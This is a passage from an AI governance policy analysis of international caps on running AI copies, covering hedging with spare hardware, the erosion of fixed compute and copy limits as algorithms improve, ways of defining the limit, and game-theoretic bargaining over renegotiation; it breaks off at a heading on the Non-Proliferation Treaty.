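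Companies might hedge too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that if developers are confident that a fixed-term limit on AI training will lapse, they can prepare to expand while it is still in force. A cap on copies with an expiry date would probably have the same effect.

A threshold state under the cap could exceed it almost at once. Levite and Dalton allow a nuclear threshold state three to six months, which would be too long to be useful for copies. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one takes twelve. A state with no spare computing could therefore count as a threshold state by the nuclear standard, provided it had chips to put in a new building. A state whose spare chips are already installed only has to interrupt their other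 work and load the weights, which might take hours. For copies, it makes more sense to reserve the term for states with a breakout time of a few days or less.

### From ten million copies to ninety million

Suppose that A may run one million copies and owns hardware able to run ten million. Its permitted copies use a tenth of its chips, and the rest do other work. Suppose also that efficiency triples every year, so each year a copy needs a third as much hardware to do the same work. The hardware could then run 30 million copies after one year and 90 million after two. By then, A would have bought no more chips and broken no rule, but it would be able to run 90 times as many copies as the cap allows.

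The tripling is an assumption. It looks cautious compared with the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, though some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware.

A state that never meant to hedge would also gain the capacity to run more copies. If B signed with hardware for exactly one million copies, better software would let it run nine million after two years. About 25 months after signing, B could run ten million, as many as A could at the start. An inspector who looked only at B's capacity then could not tell whether B had planned this. If A had the same software gains and also kept buying chips at the pace of the world market, 3.3 times as much capacity each year, it could run about 980 million copies after two years.

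The starting ratio of ten to one is also plausible. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that a leading company could run about a million copies by the end of 2027 on 6% of its computing resources. With all of its resources, the company could run nearly 17 million, or somewhat fewer if its other chips were less suited to running copies.

### Where chips differ from uranium

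*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Governments can trace advanced chips because so few companies make them. Aguirre considers chips easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. For example, they can make a chip work only in an approved place or only while it holds a valid licence.

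Enriched uranium and AI chips differ most in their lawful uses. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian purpose, so Iran's stock of it was some evidence of what Iran wanted. A large stock of AI chips reveals little about intent, because the chips have many civilian uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, and Epoch AI judges that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

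A hedging state's spare chips would probably be in use. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A government could let companies use its reserve for other lawful work and take it back in an emergency. Unlike enriched uranium in storage, the reserve would then earn money until it was needed, and outsiders would find it harder to recognise. The main drawback is that the government would have to interrupt its own country's companies on the day of the breakout.

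How strongly a surplus of chips suggests hedging also depends on what else the agreement limits. If it capped copies but not training, A could explain almost any number of chips as equipment for training its next model. MIRI's draft treaty instead limits training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge the resulting worry that chips lawfully running models today could make the breakout time for a forbidden training project too short for others to stop it. An agreement that restricted both training and copies would leave A with fewer innocent explanations, so a large surplus would look more like a hedge.

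Levite and Dalton suggest several tests for reading intent in a nuclear programme, and three of them transfer fairly well to a cap on AI copies. *Compatibility* is whether an activity fits its stated purpose in scale and timing. A's surplus would fail if A said the chips were for weather forecasting but owned fifty times what forecasters use. *Cohesion* is whether separate activities together form a known route to the forbidden thing, as would chips, power stations and management software all sized for the same ten million copies. *Consistency* is whether the programme has the ordinary features of a peaceful one. A commercial data centre does not normally give the defence ministry the right to reclaim every chip at a day's notice. A state could pass all three tests and still be hedging, but failing them would give its partners grounds to ask questions.

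Copies also need no long weapon-building stage, which is the analogy's greatest weakness. A nuclear hedger has never built a weapon, and its preparations can give it away. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and both pressed it to stop. A state under a cap on copies already runs a million of them lawfully. Any further copies would be identical, so running the permitted ones gives the state all the practice it needs to run more. A might still need weeks to find useful work for nine million more copies and people to supervise them, but the copies would be running long before that.

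The IAEA can define breakout time by the material needed for one weapon because a single bomb changes a state's position. A single extra AI copy does not, so the parties to a cap would first have to agree how many extra copies matter. Nobody has worked out such a figure. At 50,000 copies, almost any state with a few large data centres would be at the threshold, while at 50 million only the largest would be.

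### Would every AI power be a threshold state?

Any party restrained by a cap on running copies must have spare capacity on the day it signs, so it is already a threshold state unless it gives up the hardware. Every major AI power would normally be in this position. Threshold status is unusual under the NPT, because most of its members could not have built a bomb quickly if they had wanted to.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, if the agents used frontier models. Caps of one million copies each for the United States and China would together allow about 6% of even the lower figure.

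Some countries with large data centres would still fall short of the threshold. A state whose data centres belong to a foreign company may have neither the model weights nor the legal power to decide what the chips run. A state that rents computing power abroad could lose access as soon as it broke the agreement.

If every major party were at the threshold, reaching it would no longer serve as a warning, so governments would watch the size of one another's reserves instead. Levite and Dalton think that banning nuclear threshold status is infeasible, but that states at the threshold should face stricter transparency requirements. Under a cap on copies, those requirements would apply to both leading powers, which might make them easier to accept than rules aimed at one suspect state.

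Transparency can also expose a state's secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify. Biotechnology is hard to inspect, because the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it contains many trade secrets. Daley places large AI data centres between the two. They are conspicuous, but a single one may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and an inspector might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are.

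Daley is discussing limits on training. The difficulty would be greater under a cap on copies, because how fast a state can mobilise its computing is a large part of its hedge. A state with a strong reserve might welcome inspectors who could confirm it, as Iran advertised its uranium, while a state with a weak reserve would have reason to keep them out.

### Two reserves facing each other

Mutual hedging could make the cap more stable by making a breach less rewarding. If A started nine million extra copies and B had a reserve, B could start nine million of its own within hours of finding out. The race would then begin almost level, and A would have only about an even chance of winning. Without a reserve, B would need at least several months to build one, while A pulled ahead.

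As the reserves grow, a short delay in responding to a breach gives the violator a bigger head start. Suppose B needs three days to notice A's breach and respond. At signing, nine million extra copies would do as much work in those three days as A's permitted million does in 27 days. Two years later, with 89 million extra copies, A would get 267 days' worth of work in the same three days, almost ten times as much.

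A simple game shows how these two effects compete. In a crisis, A and B each decide whether to wait or to start their reserves. If both wait, each gets 10. A state that starts alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 2, and if both start, each gets 5. Neither wants to start if it is sure the other will wait. But if A thinks the chance that B will start is above 40%, A does better on average by starting.

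If a quick response raised the value of being second from 2 to 4, A would wait until that chance passed 67%. If larger reserves instead raised the value of starting alone from 8 to 9, A would start once it passed 25%. The payoffs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Each side is more patient when it can respond quickly and less patient when it has more to gain by moving first. Better software enlarges the reserves every year, so a balance that felt safe at signing could become tense without either government doing anything.

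B would also find A's reserve hard to measure. It could count A's chips from outside, but the number of copies they can run depends on software that A keeps secret. The same buildings might hold a reserve of 29 million copies or 89 million. If B assumed the larger number, it would add to its own reserve, and A might then do the same.

Unlike bombs, copies can be switched off, which has a steadying effect. A government that started its reserve because of a false alarm could stop it an hour later and let inspectors confirm that it had. But governments might also start their reserves more readily, as a precaution they expect to reverse.

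Rivals will probably accept mutual hedging most readily when neither can be sure that a temporary lead would last. Daley thinks this is true of mutual monitoring, and that a leader who expects a decisive advantage has little reason to take part. If A could use 267 days' worth of extra work to develop a much better model, B would activate its reserve too late, and both sides would fear being second. Aarne and Petrie warn that this fear might remain even under an agreement that dealt with every other danger from AI. They expect states to want assurances that AI development will not upset the balance of power between them. Under a cap on copies, such an assurance would have to cover spare capacity as well as running copies.

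### Three ways to define the limit

How much spare capacity a state may lawfully keep depends on what the agreement counts. It could limit running copies, total hardware or total work. Work could mean either the arithmetic operations the copies use or the tasks they finish. The table applies each type of limit to A after two years of tripling efficiency, with every limit set at signing to match one million copies. It assumes copies need less computing power over time but get no better at their work.

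| What the agreement limits | Copies A may run after two years | Copies A's hardware could run | How far A could exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1 million | 90 million | 90 times |
| Total hardware | 9 million | 9 million | Not at all without more hardware |
| Work, counted in operations | 9 million | 90 million | 10 times |
| Work, counted in finished tasks | 1 million | 90 million | 90 times |

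In every row, the ninefold gain in efficiency increases either the number of copies A may run or the reserve it may hold. A fixed limit cannot prevent both increases. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would let an international agency lower its limits on computation to compensate for better algorithms, but states would have to keep accepting tighter limits.

A limit on hardware leaves the least room for hedging. To comply, A would have to give up nine-tenths of its chips. It could still lawfully put up empty buildings, add power stations and sign contracts with chip makers, but its breakout time would rise from hours to months. However, film studios and weather services would lose chips too, and if the agreement exempted them, the exempt chips could become the reserve. Drafters would also need a good unit of measurement. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the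 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling on raw computing would not have captured the additional growth, a factor of about 1.8.

Scher and colleagues' draft takes a milder approach to hardware. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, NVIDIA chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Applied to a cap on copies, this rule would let the parties see where most of the spare capacity was but wouldn't reduce it.

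Counting running copies leaves the most room for hedging, although it sounds like the simplest method. The count also depends heavily on how a copy is defined. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two years' output of AI hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. A state could therefore fill all its chips with a million copies of a very large model, show inspectors no spare capacity, and still be able to run many millions of copies of smaller models instead.

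Speed causes a similar problem. The million copies in AI 2027's forecast each think at 50 times human speed, but a plain count would treat them as equal to a million slow ones. Counting in human equivalents can give very different totals depending on the method. Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy and compared the result with that of an older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. The older method gave about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate.

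A limit on work avoids some of this, because a fast copy uses up more of the allowance than a slow one. The nearest published model is in Aguirre's essay, which proposes that no AI system should run at more than 10^20 operations per second. That ceiling applies to each system separately, so a state could run any number of systems below it. A cap on copies would have to limit a country's total operations per second instead. Operations are fairly easy to meter. Finished tasks are closer to what rivals worry about, but they have no agreed unit, and counting them leaves as large a reserve as counting copies.

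Aguirre also describes a control that could shrink the reserve under any of these definitions. A chip could do a set amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence. If an international agency issued the licences, A could own enough hardware for 90 million copies and still be unable to start them within hours. But A would have to give that agency the power to switch off part of its economy, and it would want proof that B's chips needed licences from the same agency.

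## Erosion: when the cap stays in force but limits less

Better technology alone can erode a cap. The parties can erode it further by interpreting the terms generously or postponing the duties that make the terms work. The evidence comes from European law, AI companies' own safety policies and draft limits on AI training, so applying it to caps on copies is an inference.

### How fast a fixed number loosens

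The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. But the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit one year after signing would produce a model as capable as one that needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. After two years the figure would be 9 × 10^24, and after a little over four years it would be 10^26, a hundred times the limit.

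Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that might not give the parties time to lower the limit, as steady progress would.

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a capability that an earlier model reached. It finds a rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year for 2023 to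 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that this result is largely due to a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

The table shows what each rate would do to a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What a run at the limit would have taken at signing, after three years | Time until the limit allows what once took 10^26 FLOP |
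|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10^27 FLOP | 2 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted mean) | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.1 years |

All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that developers often keep their training compute secret, that benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for tracking long trends, and that some estimates rest on a handful of models. Still, almost all the evidence suggests a severalfold fall each year.

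The same progress makes violations easier to hide. The 16 H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only a week to perform 10^22. Once the computation needed to train a given kind of model has fallen a hundredfold, a hidden cluster of that size could train it in a week instead of two years. Barnett (2026) therefore expects in *The Closing Window* that the parties would have to lower the limit and might have to monitor ever smaller clusters. He thinks governing AI through limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

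### A training limit may slow its own erosion

Some of the most important algorithms help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. By the paper's extrapolation, two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If so, much of the apparent progress came from using the same few algorithms in ever larger runs, and a limit on training would stop such gains.

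Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold, or roughly 1.9-fold a year, if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would need about seven years to achieve what once took 10^26, instead of about four at the faster rate.

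The experiments behind these figures went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, so nobody knows how well the figures describe runs near that limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term constraint on computation might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

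Developers could also train small models on the output of large ones, which is known as distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computation. Between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP existed in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using many of them, so developers could distill from them in small permitted runs.

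### A million better copies

A cap on copies would limit less as each copy improved, and parties would have good reason to use spare hardware to run their permitted copies with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance by about threefold a year. But the price of running the most capable models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. If A has hardware for ten million copies but may run only one million, it can give each copy ten times as much computation. After a year of threefold efficiency gains, that would be worth thirty times the original amount. The copies would probably not do thirty times as much work, since the most capable models need more and more computation for each further gain, but they would do more than the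 parties expected when they agreed to the cap.

Copies can also learn to do new kinds of work. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI might automate AI research. It separates efficiency, the output per unit of computation on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation nonprofit METR found that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needed a human.

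These estimates imply that a cap on copies could loosen quickly even if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. That growth alone would cut the share of tasks that only humans can do by more than two-thirds each year. If copies could do half of all tasks at signing, they could do about 84% a year later and 95% after two years. The estimates concern software and research tasks, so they may not apply to the rest of the economy.

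The cap might still help keep AI progress from continuing to accelerate. In Tadepalli's model, progress on fixed hardware cannot keep accelerating unless the supply of AI labour grows, and efficiency gains act like population growth among AI researchers. A fixed population could not sustain the acceleration, however many kinds of task it mastered. But in the model, a copy that does a task better is equivalent to several cheaper copies that do it adequately. A cap on numbers would stop a party from adding copies but not from improving them, and the permitted copies could do much of the research themselves.

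### Exemptions, definitions and small breaches

A limit could loosen through its wording even if the technology didn't change. Scher and colleagues' draft allows an international technical body to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe", even above 10^24 FLOP. A system that can only steer a car is a reasonable exception. The open-ended last category is riskier. The United States and China can each veto an exemption, but they might agree not to block each other's.

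The draft's definitions also leave gaps. They define a training run as a process that changes a model's weights, so having a finished model reason for longer does not count, though it can make the model more capable. Models that predate the agreement may be trained further with up to 10^23 FLOP per run. A developer might argue that ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP should count separately and are therefore lawful. American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so the argument would work only if both accepted it. The draft closes other gaps, for instance by forbidding owners to split up a cluster of chips to escape monitoring.

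Copies would be harder to define than training runs, because AI agents often start other agents to help them. If the agreement counted an agent and its helpers as one copy, and the average agent had four helpers, a limit of one million copies would allow five million running instances. If the parties also exempted 300,000 agents and their helpers for hospitals and safety testing, A could run 6.5 million instances without filing a false report.

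Small breaches are a different problem, because some tolerance is sensible. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Engineers could not predict the size of an explosion exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A cap on copies would need a similar allowance, if only because data-centre software might briefly start too many copies.

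Each excess that B tolerates can become the baseline for judging the next. If B tolerates increases of up to 5% over the previous year, A can grow from 1 million copies to 1.63 million in ten years without any single increase large enough to make B end the agreement. If B always measures from the original limit, the tolerated excess never passes 50,000 copies.

### Duties that governments postpone

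A government can also keep a limit in law but delay the rules that give it force. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

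The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the law's aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. One problem was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, or on final deadlines if they were still late. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which give companies less reason to hope that slow standards will delay their duties.

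The Omnibus loosened some rules but also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Lawmakers changed the text openly, so the loosening was not erosion in the strict sense. But for sixteen months, the AI Act is in force without the protections that the high-risk duties would have given people.

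Parties to a cap on copies could similarly keep the numerical limit but postpone inspections, much as Russia suspended New START in 2023 while promising to respect its limits on warheads. They could also let the cap weaken by leaving it unchanged, since better algorithms make a fixed limit less restrictive every year. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country could therefore end the reduction by withholding its approval.

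Barnett expects restraint to meet more political resistance as people come to depend on AI and AI companies gain influence. A cap that is easy to tighten in its first year may therefore be very hard to tighten by its fifth.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety policies show how competition can weaken a promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The new version said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards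 at one company prevent less harm if the same capability is available elsewhere.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version no longer bound Anthropic to do this regardless of what its rivals did. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

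Both changes suggest that one-sided restraint is hard to keep up in a race, even for companies that publicly worry about the dangers. They are weaker evidence about treaties, because a company that holds back gets nothing from its competitors in return, whereas a party to a cap gets the other parties' restraint. A company can also rewrite its policy on its own, while A needs B's agreement to change a treaty. Anthropic's argument even supports a binding agreement, since the company complained that others were free to continue. However, both companies profit from releasing better models, so their stated reasons deserve some caution.

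The closest parallel is a treaty that leaves some countries out. A might demand a clause letting it exceed the cap if an outsider ran more than a million copies. The clause could keep A from withdrawing, but any outsider with enough chips could then loosen the cap for everyone.

### Restricting research as well as compute

Scher and colleagues want to slow technical erosion by restricting the research that causes it. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no way to stop dangerous AI without them. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling,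 would remain unrestricted.

If the restrictions cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, developers would need more than seventeen years, instead of four, to do within a limit of 10^24 FLOP what once took 10^26. But a single discovery as important as the transformer would shorten that time by more than seven years.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Those are few enough to monitor, but millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group testing a new approach might need only ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them, and that states may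 be as unwilling to open secret research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres. If AI systems did the research, rules aimed at human scientists would achieve far less.

Some of the burden would fall on people who had done nothing dangerous. Everyone would go without cheaper and better AI, and the draft would forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have not settled whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, though they think uncontrolled AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

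Forethought's argument weakens the case for accepting these drawbacks. If most algorithmic gains depend on large training runs, a limit on training loosens more slowly and the parties have less need to police research. The argument also implies that restricting research works badly where training runs keep growing, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. A cap on copies that left training unrestricted would have this problem. It would also need much broader research restrictions, since almost any improvement to a commercial AI product makes each copy more useful. Restricting research therefore makes most sense for an agreement that limits training as well as copies.

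### When a looser limit is justified

Parties may have good reasons to loosen a limit. If new tests showed that certain copies were much safer than the parties had feared, exempting them would leave the cap's purpose intact. Rising costs or a rival's misconduct may also justify a change, but neither shows that the danger has fallen, so the parties should admit that they are accepting more risk. OpenAI's clause at least required a public announcement, which would make it harder to loosen the limit quietly.

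The Digital Omnibus is a borderline case of erosion. A delay can be reasonable when companies do not yet know how to meet a duty, because such a duty may protect few people. This delay will look like an adjustment if the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 as planned, but much more like erosion if they are postponed again on the same grounds.

Whether a cap on copies has eroded also depends on what the parties wanted from it. If A and B wanted to limit the total work AI does, the cap erodes whenever copies improve. If they only wanted to preserve the balance between them, improvement does no harm as long as both sides' copies improve equally. But if A's copies became ten times as productive and B's only three times, A's million copies would do more than three times as much work as B's million. B would then have a serious grievance, even though A had not breached the agreement.

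## Renegotiating the cap as AI advances

If A's copies became far more productive than B's, the two states could renegotiate the cap instead of abandoning it. They might raise the limit, divide it differently, or have one side compensate the other. Whether any new terms would satisfy both depends on what each could expect outside the agreement.

### When a better offer can keep a state in

Suppose that a cap on copies is worth 10 a year to each of two states, A and B, and that each could expect only 2 in an unrestrained race. A's AI then improves until A could expect 12 outside the cap, while B could still expect only 2. A would now rather leave. B can keep A in by conceding something worth at least 2 a year, and B would do better in a race only if it conceded more than 8. A deal is possible because the cap is worth 20 to the two states together, while a race would give them only 14.

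A could get anywhere from 12 to 18, depending on how well each side bargains. If they share the extra 6 equally, A gets 15 and B gets 5. A's share has risen from 10 to 15 because its exit value rose, even though it never left. A would gain another 0.5 each time its exit value rose by 1, so it has a reason to build spare data centres even if it means to stay. This hedging is wasteful for the pair. If A raises its exit value to 14, it gets 16 and B gets 4, but the cap now gives them together only 4 more than a race would, instead of 6.

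Once A can expect 19 from leaving, the two exit values add up to 21, so no division of the cap's joint value of 20 would keep both states in. B cannot offer A more than 18 without doing worse than it would in a race. Only making the cap more valuable could save it. Suppose new monitoring tools made it safe for each state to run two million copies, raising the joint value to 24. B could then offer A 20 and keep 4. If the extra copies instead made AI more dangerous, the joint value would fall and the cap would collapse sooner.

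The same reasoning extends Aarne and Petrie's model, which compares cooperation, worth 1 to each side, with a race that one side wins. They note that a state lagging in AI could offer concessions to a leader that didn't want an equal agreement. With their figures of 1.5 for the value of winning and 0.1 for the chance of catastrophe, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race and the laggard expects 0.27. The laggard therefore has to concede only 0.08, and could concede up to 0.73 before a race became the better option. The two expected payoffs add up to 1.35 however large the leader's advantage, and cooperation is worth 2 in total, so some deal always exists at these figures. No deal is possible once the value of winning passes about 2.2, which is also the point at which two evenly matched rivals would stop cooperating.

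This result assumes that one state can transfer value to the other without loss, which is doubtful. B might, for example, let A run 1.5 million copies while keeping to one million itself. But the extra copies would help A improve its AI, and A could demand more the following year. Money or access to B's markets would strengthen A less directly, though A could spend the money on chips.

Promises of later payment face the commitment problem. Suppose B cannot make a concession this year and offers A twice as much next year. If B is catching up, A's exit value may have fallen to 9 by then. A would then stay in the cap without any payment, so B would have no reason to keep its promise. A can foresee this and leave while its exit is still worth 12. A's promises are no more reliable, since it could threaten to leave again once its exit value reached 15. The states could reduce both problems with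 a payment for each year of restraint, as long as neither's position changed too much within a year.

### Conditions for raising the limit

The parties could avoid some of this bargaining by agreeing in advance on a condition for relaxing the cap. Finke examines how such conditions might work for a limit on training compute signed by China and the NATO states. Earlier treaties offer little guidance. None of the arms treaties and environmental agreements Finke surveyed, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Paris Agreement, sets a test for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. Their termination rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

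Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, here in order of importance:

- *Accuracy*: meeting the condition really shows that the risks have fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it by any available route.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, without which it is more likely to break the rules.
- *Verifiability*: all parties can tell whether someone has met the condition.
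- *Precedent*: earlier agreements have used something similar with success.

This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and that they expect AI to raise economic growth substantially. Finke grades seven possibilities.

| What would allow a higher limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
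| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition the parties specify later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Parties that had relied on the first trial would have raised the limit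 too early.

The parties could also ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe would be without the cap. Governments might reject the answer because they weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently or tolerate more risk than the council.

A record without serious incidents is easier to understand, but a state that wanted to keep the limit could stage an incident. The high grade for verifiability also looks generous, since Finke admits that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. A global AI project would ease the race between companies. But if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the limit in place by staying out.

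Raising a cap on copies would be easier to reverse than raising a limit on training, though this is an inference. The parties could permit another 100,000 copies in a few monitored data centres, watch the results, and switch the copies off if something went wrong. A model trained above an agreed limit would still exist as a file that someone could steal or copy. But the trial would have to be short, because businesses would soon depend on the extra copies.

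### Five years to write the test

Nobody can yet write an accurate test for when to raise the cap, so Finke recommends writing it later. The precedent is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), whose members first committed mainly to research, then agreed to binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would apply the cap from the start and postpone only the test.

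The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of year 5, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly an outsider could build a large data centre.

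Requiring the parties' consent protects them from an organisation that is too strict or too lax, but it also lets one state block the conditions. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of signatories could be enough. For a cap on copies, that group would presumably have to include the United States and China, so the most likely source of deadlock would remain.

Five years is also long enough for better algorithms to erode a fixed training limit, so the limit might already have lost much of its effect by the time the parties write a test for raising it.

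### What happens if the talks fail

Under Finke's proposal, a state that wanted the limit to end could reject the conditions and then refuse an extension. The rule for what happens if talks fail therefore affects what each side can demand during the talks.

Suppose again that A could expect 12 outside the cap, and that withdrawing would reduce this by 3 through lost trade and reputation. If the cap continues until someone withdraws, leaving is worth only 9 to A, which is less than the 10 it has now, so B need not concede anything. If the cap expires, A can leave without withdrawing and get the full 12, so B has to offer it at least 2 more to stay. Continuation therefore favours those who want the limit, but only until the value A expects outside the cap passes 13, when A can credibly threaten to withdraw.

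An expiry date may still be worth having. A government unsure about AI might sign a five-year agreement but refuse a permanent one, and a deadline makes the parties reconsider a cap that technology has overtaken. But the date also gives interested companies something to organise around, as Finke notes, and cooperation can unravel backwards from a known end date.

### The permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

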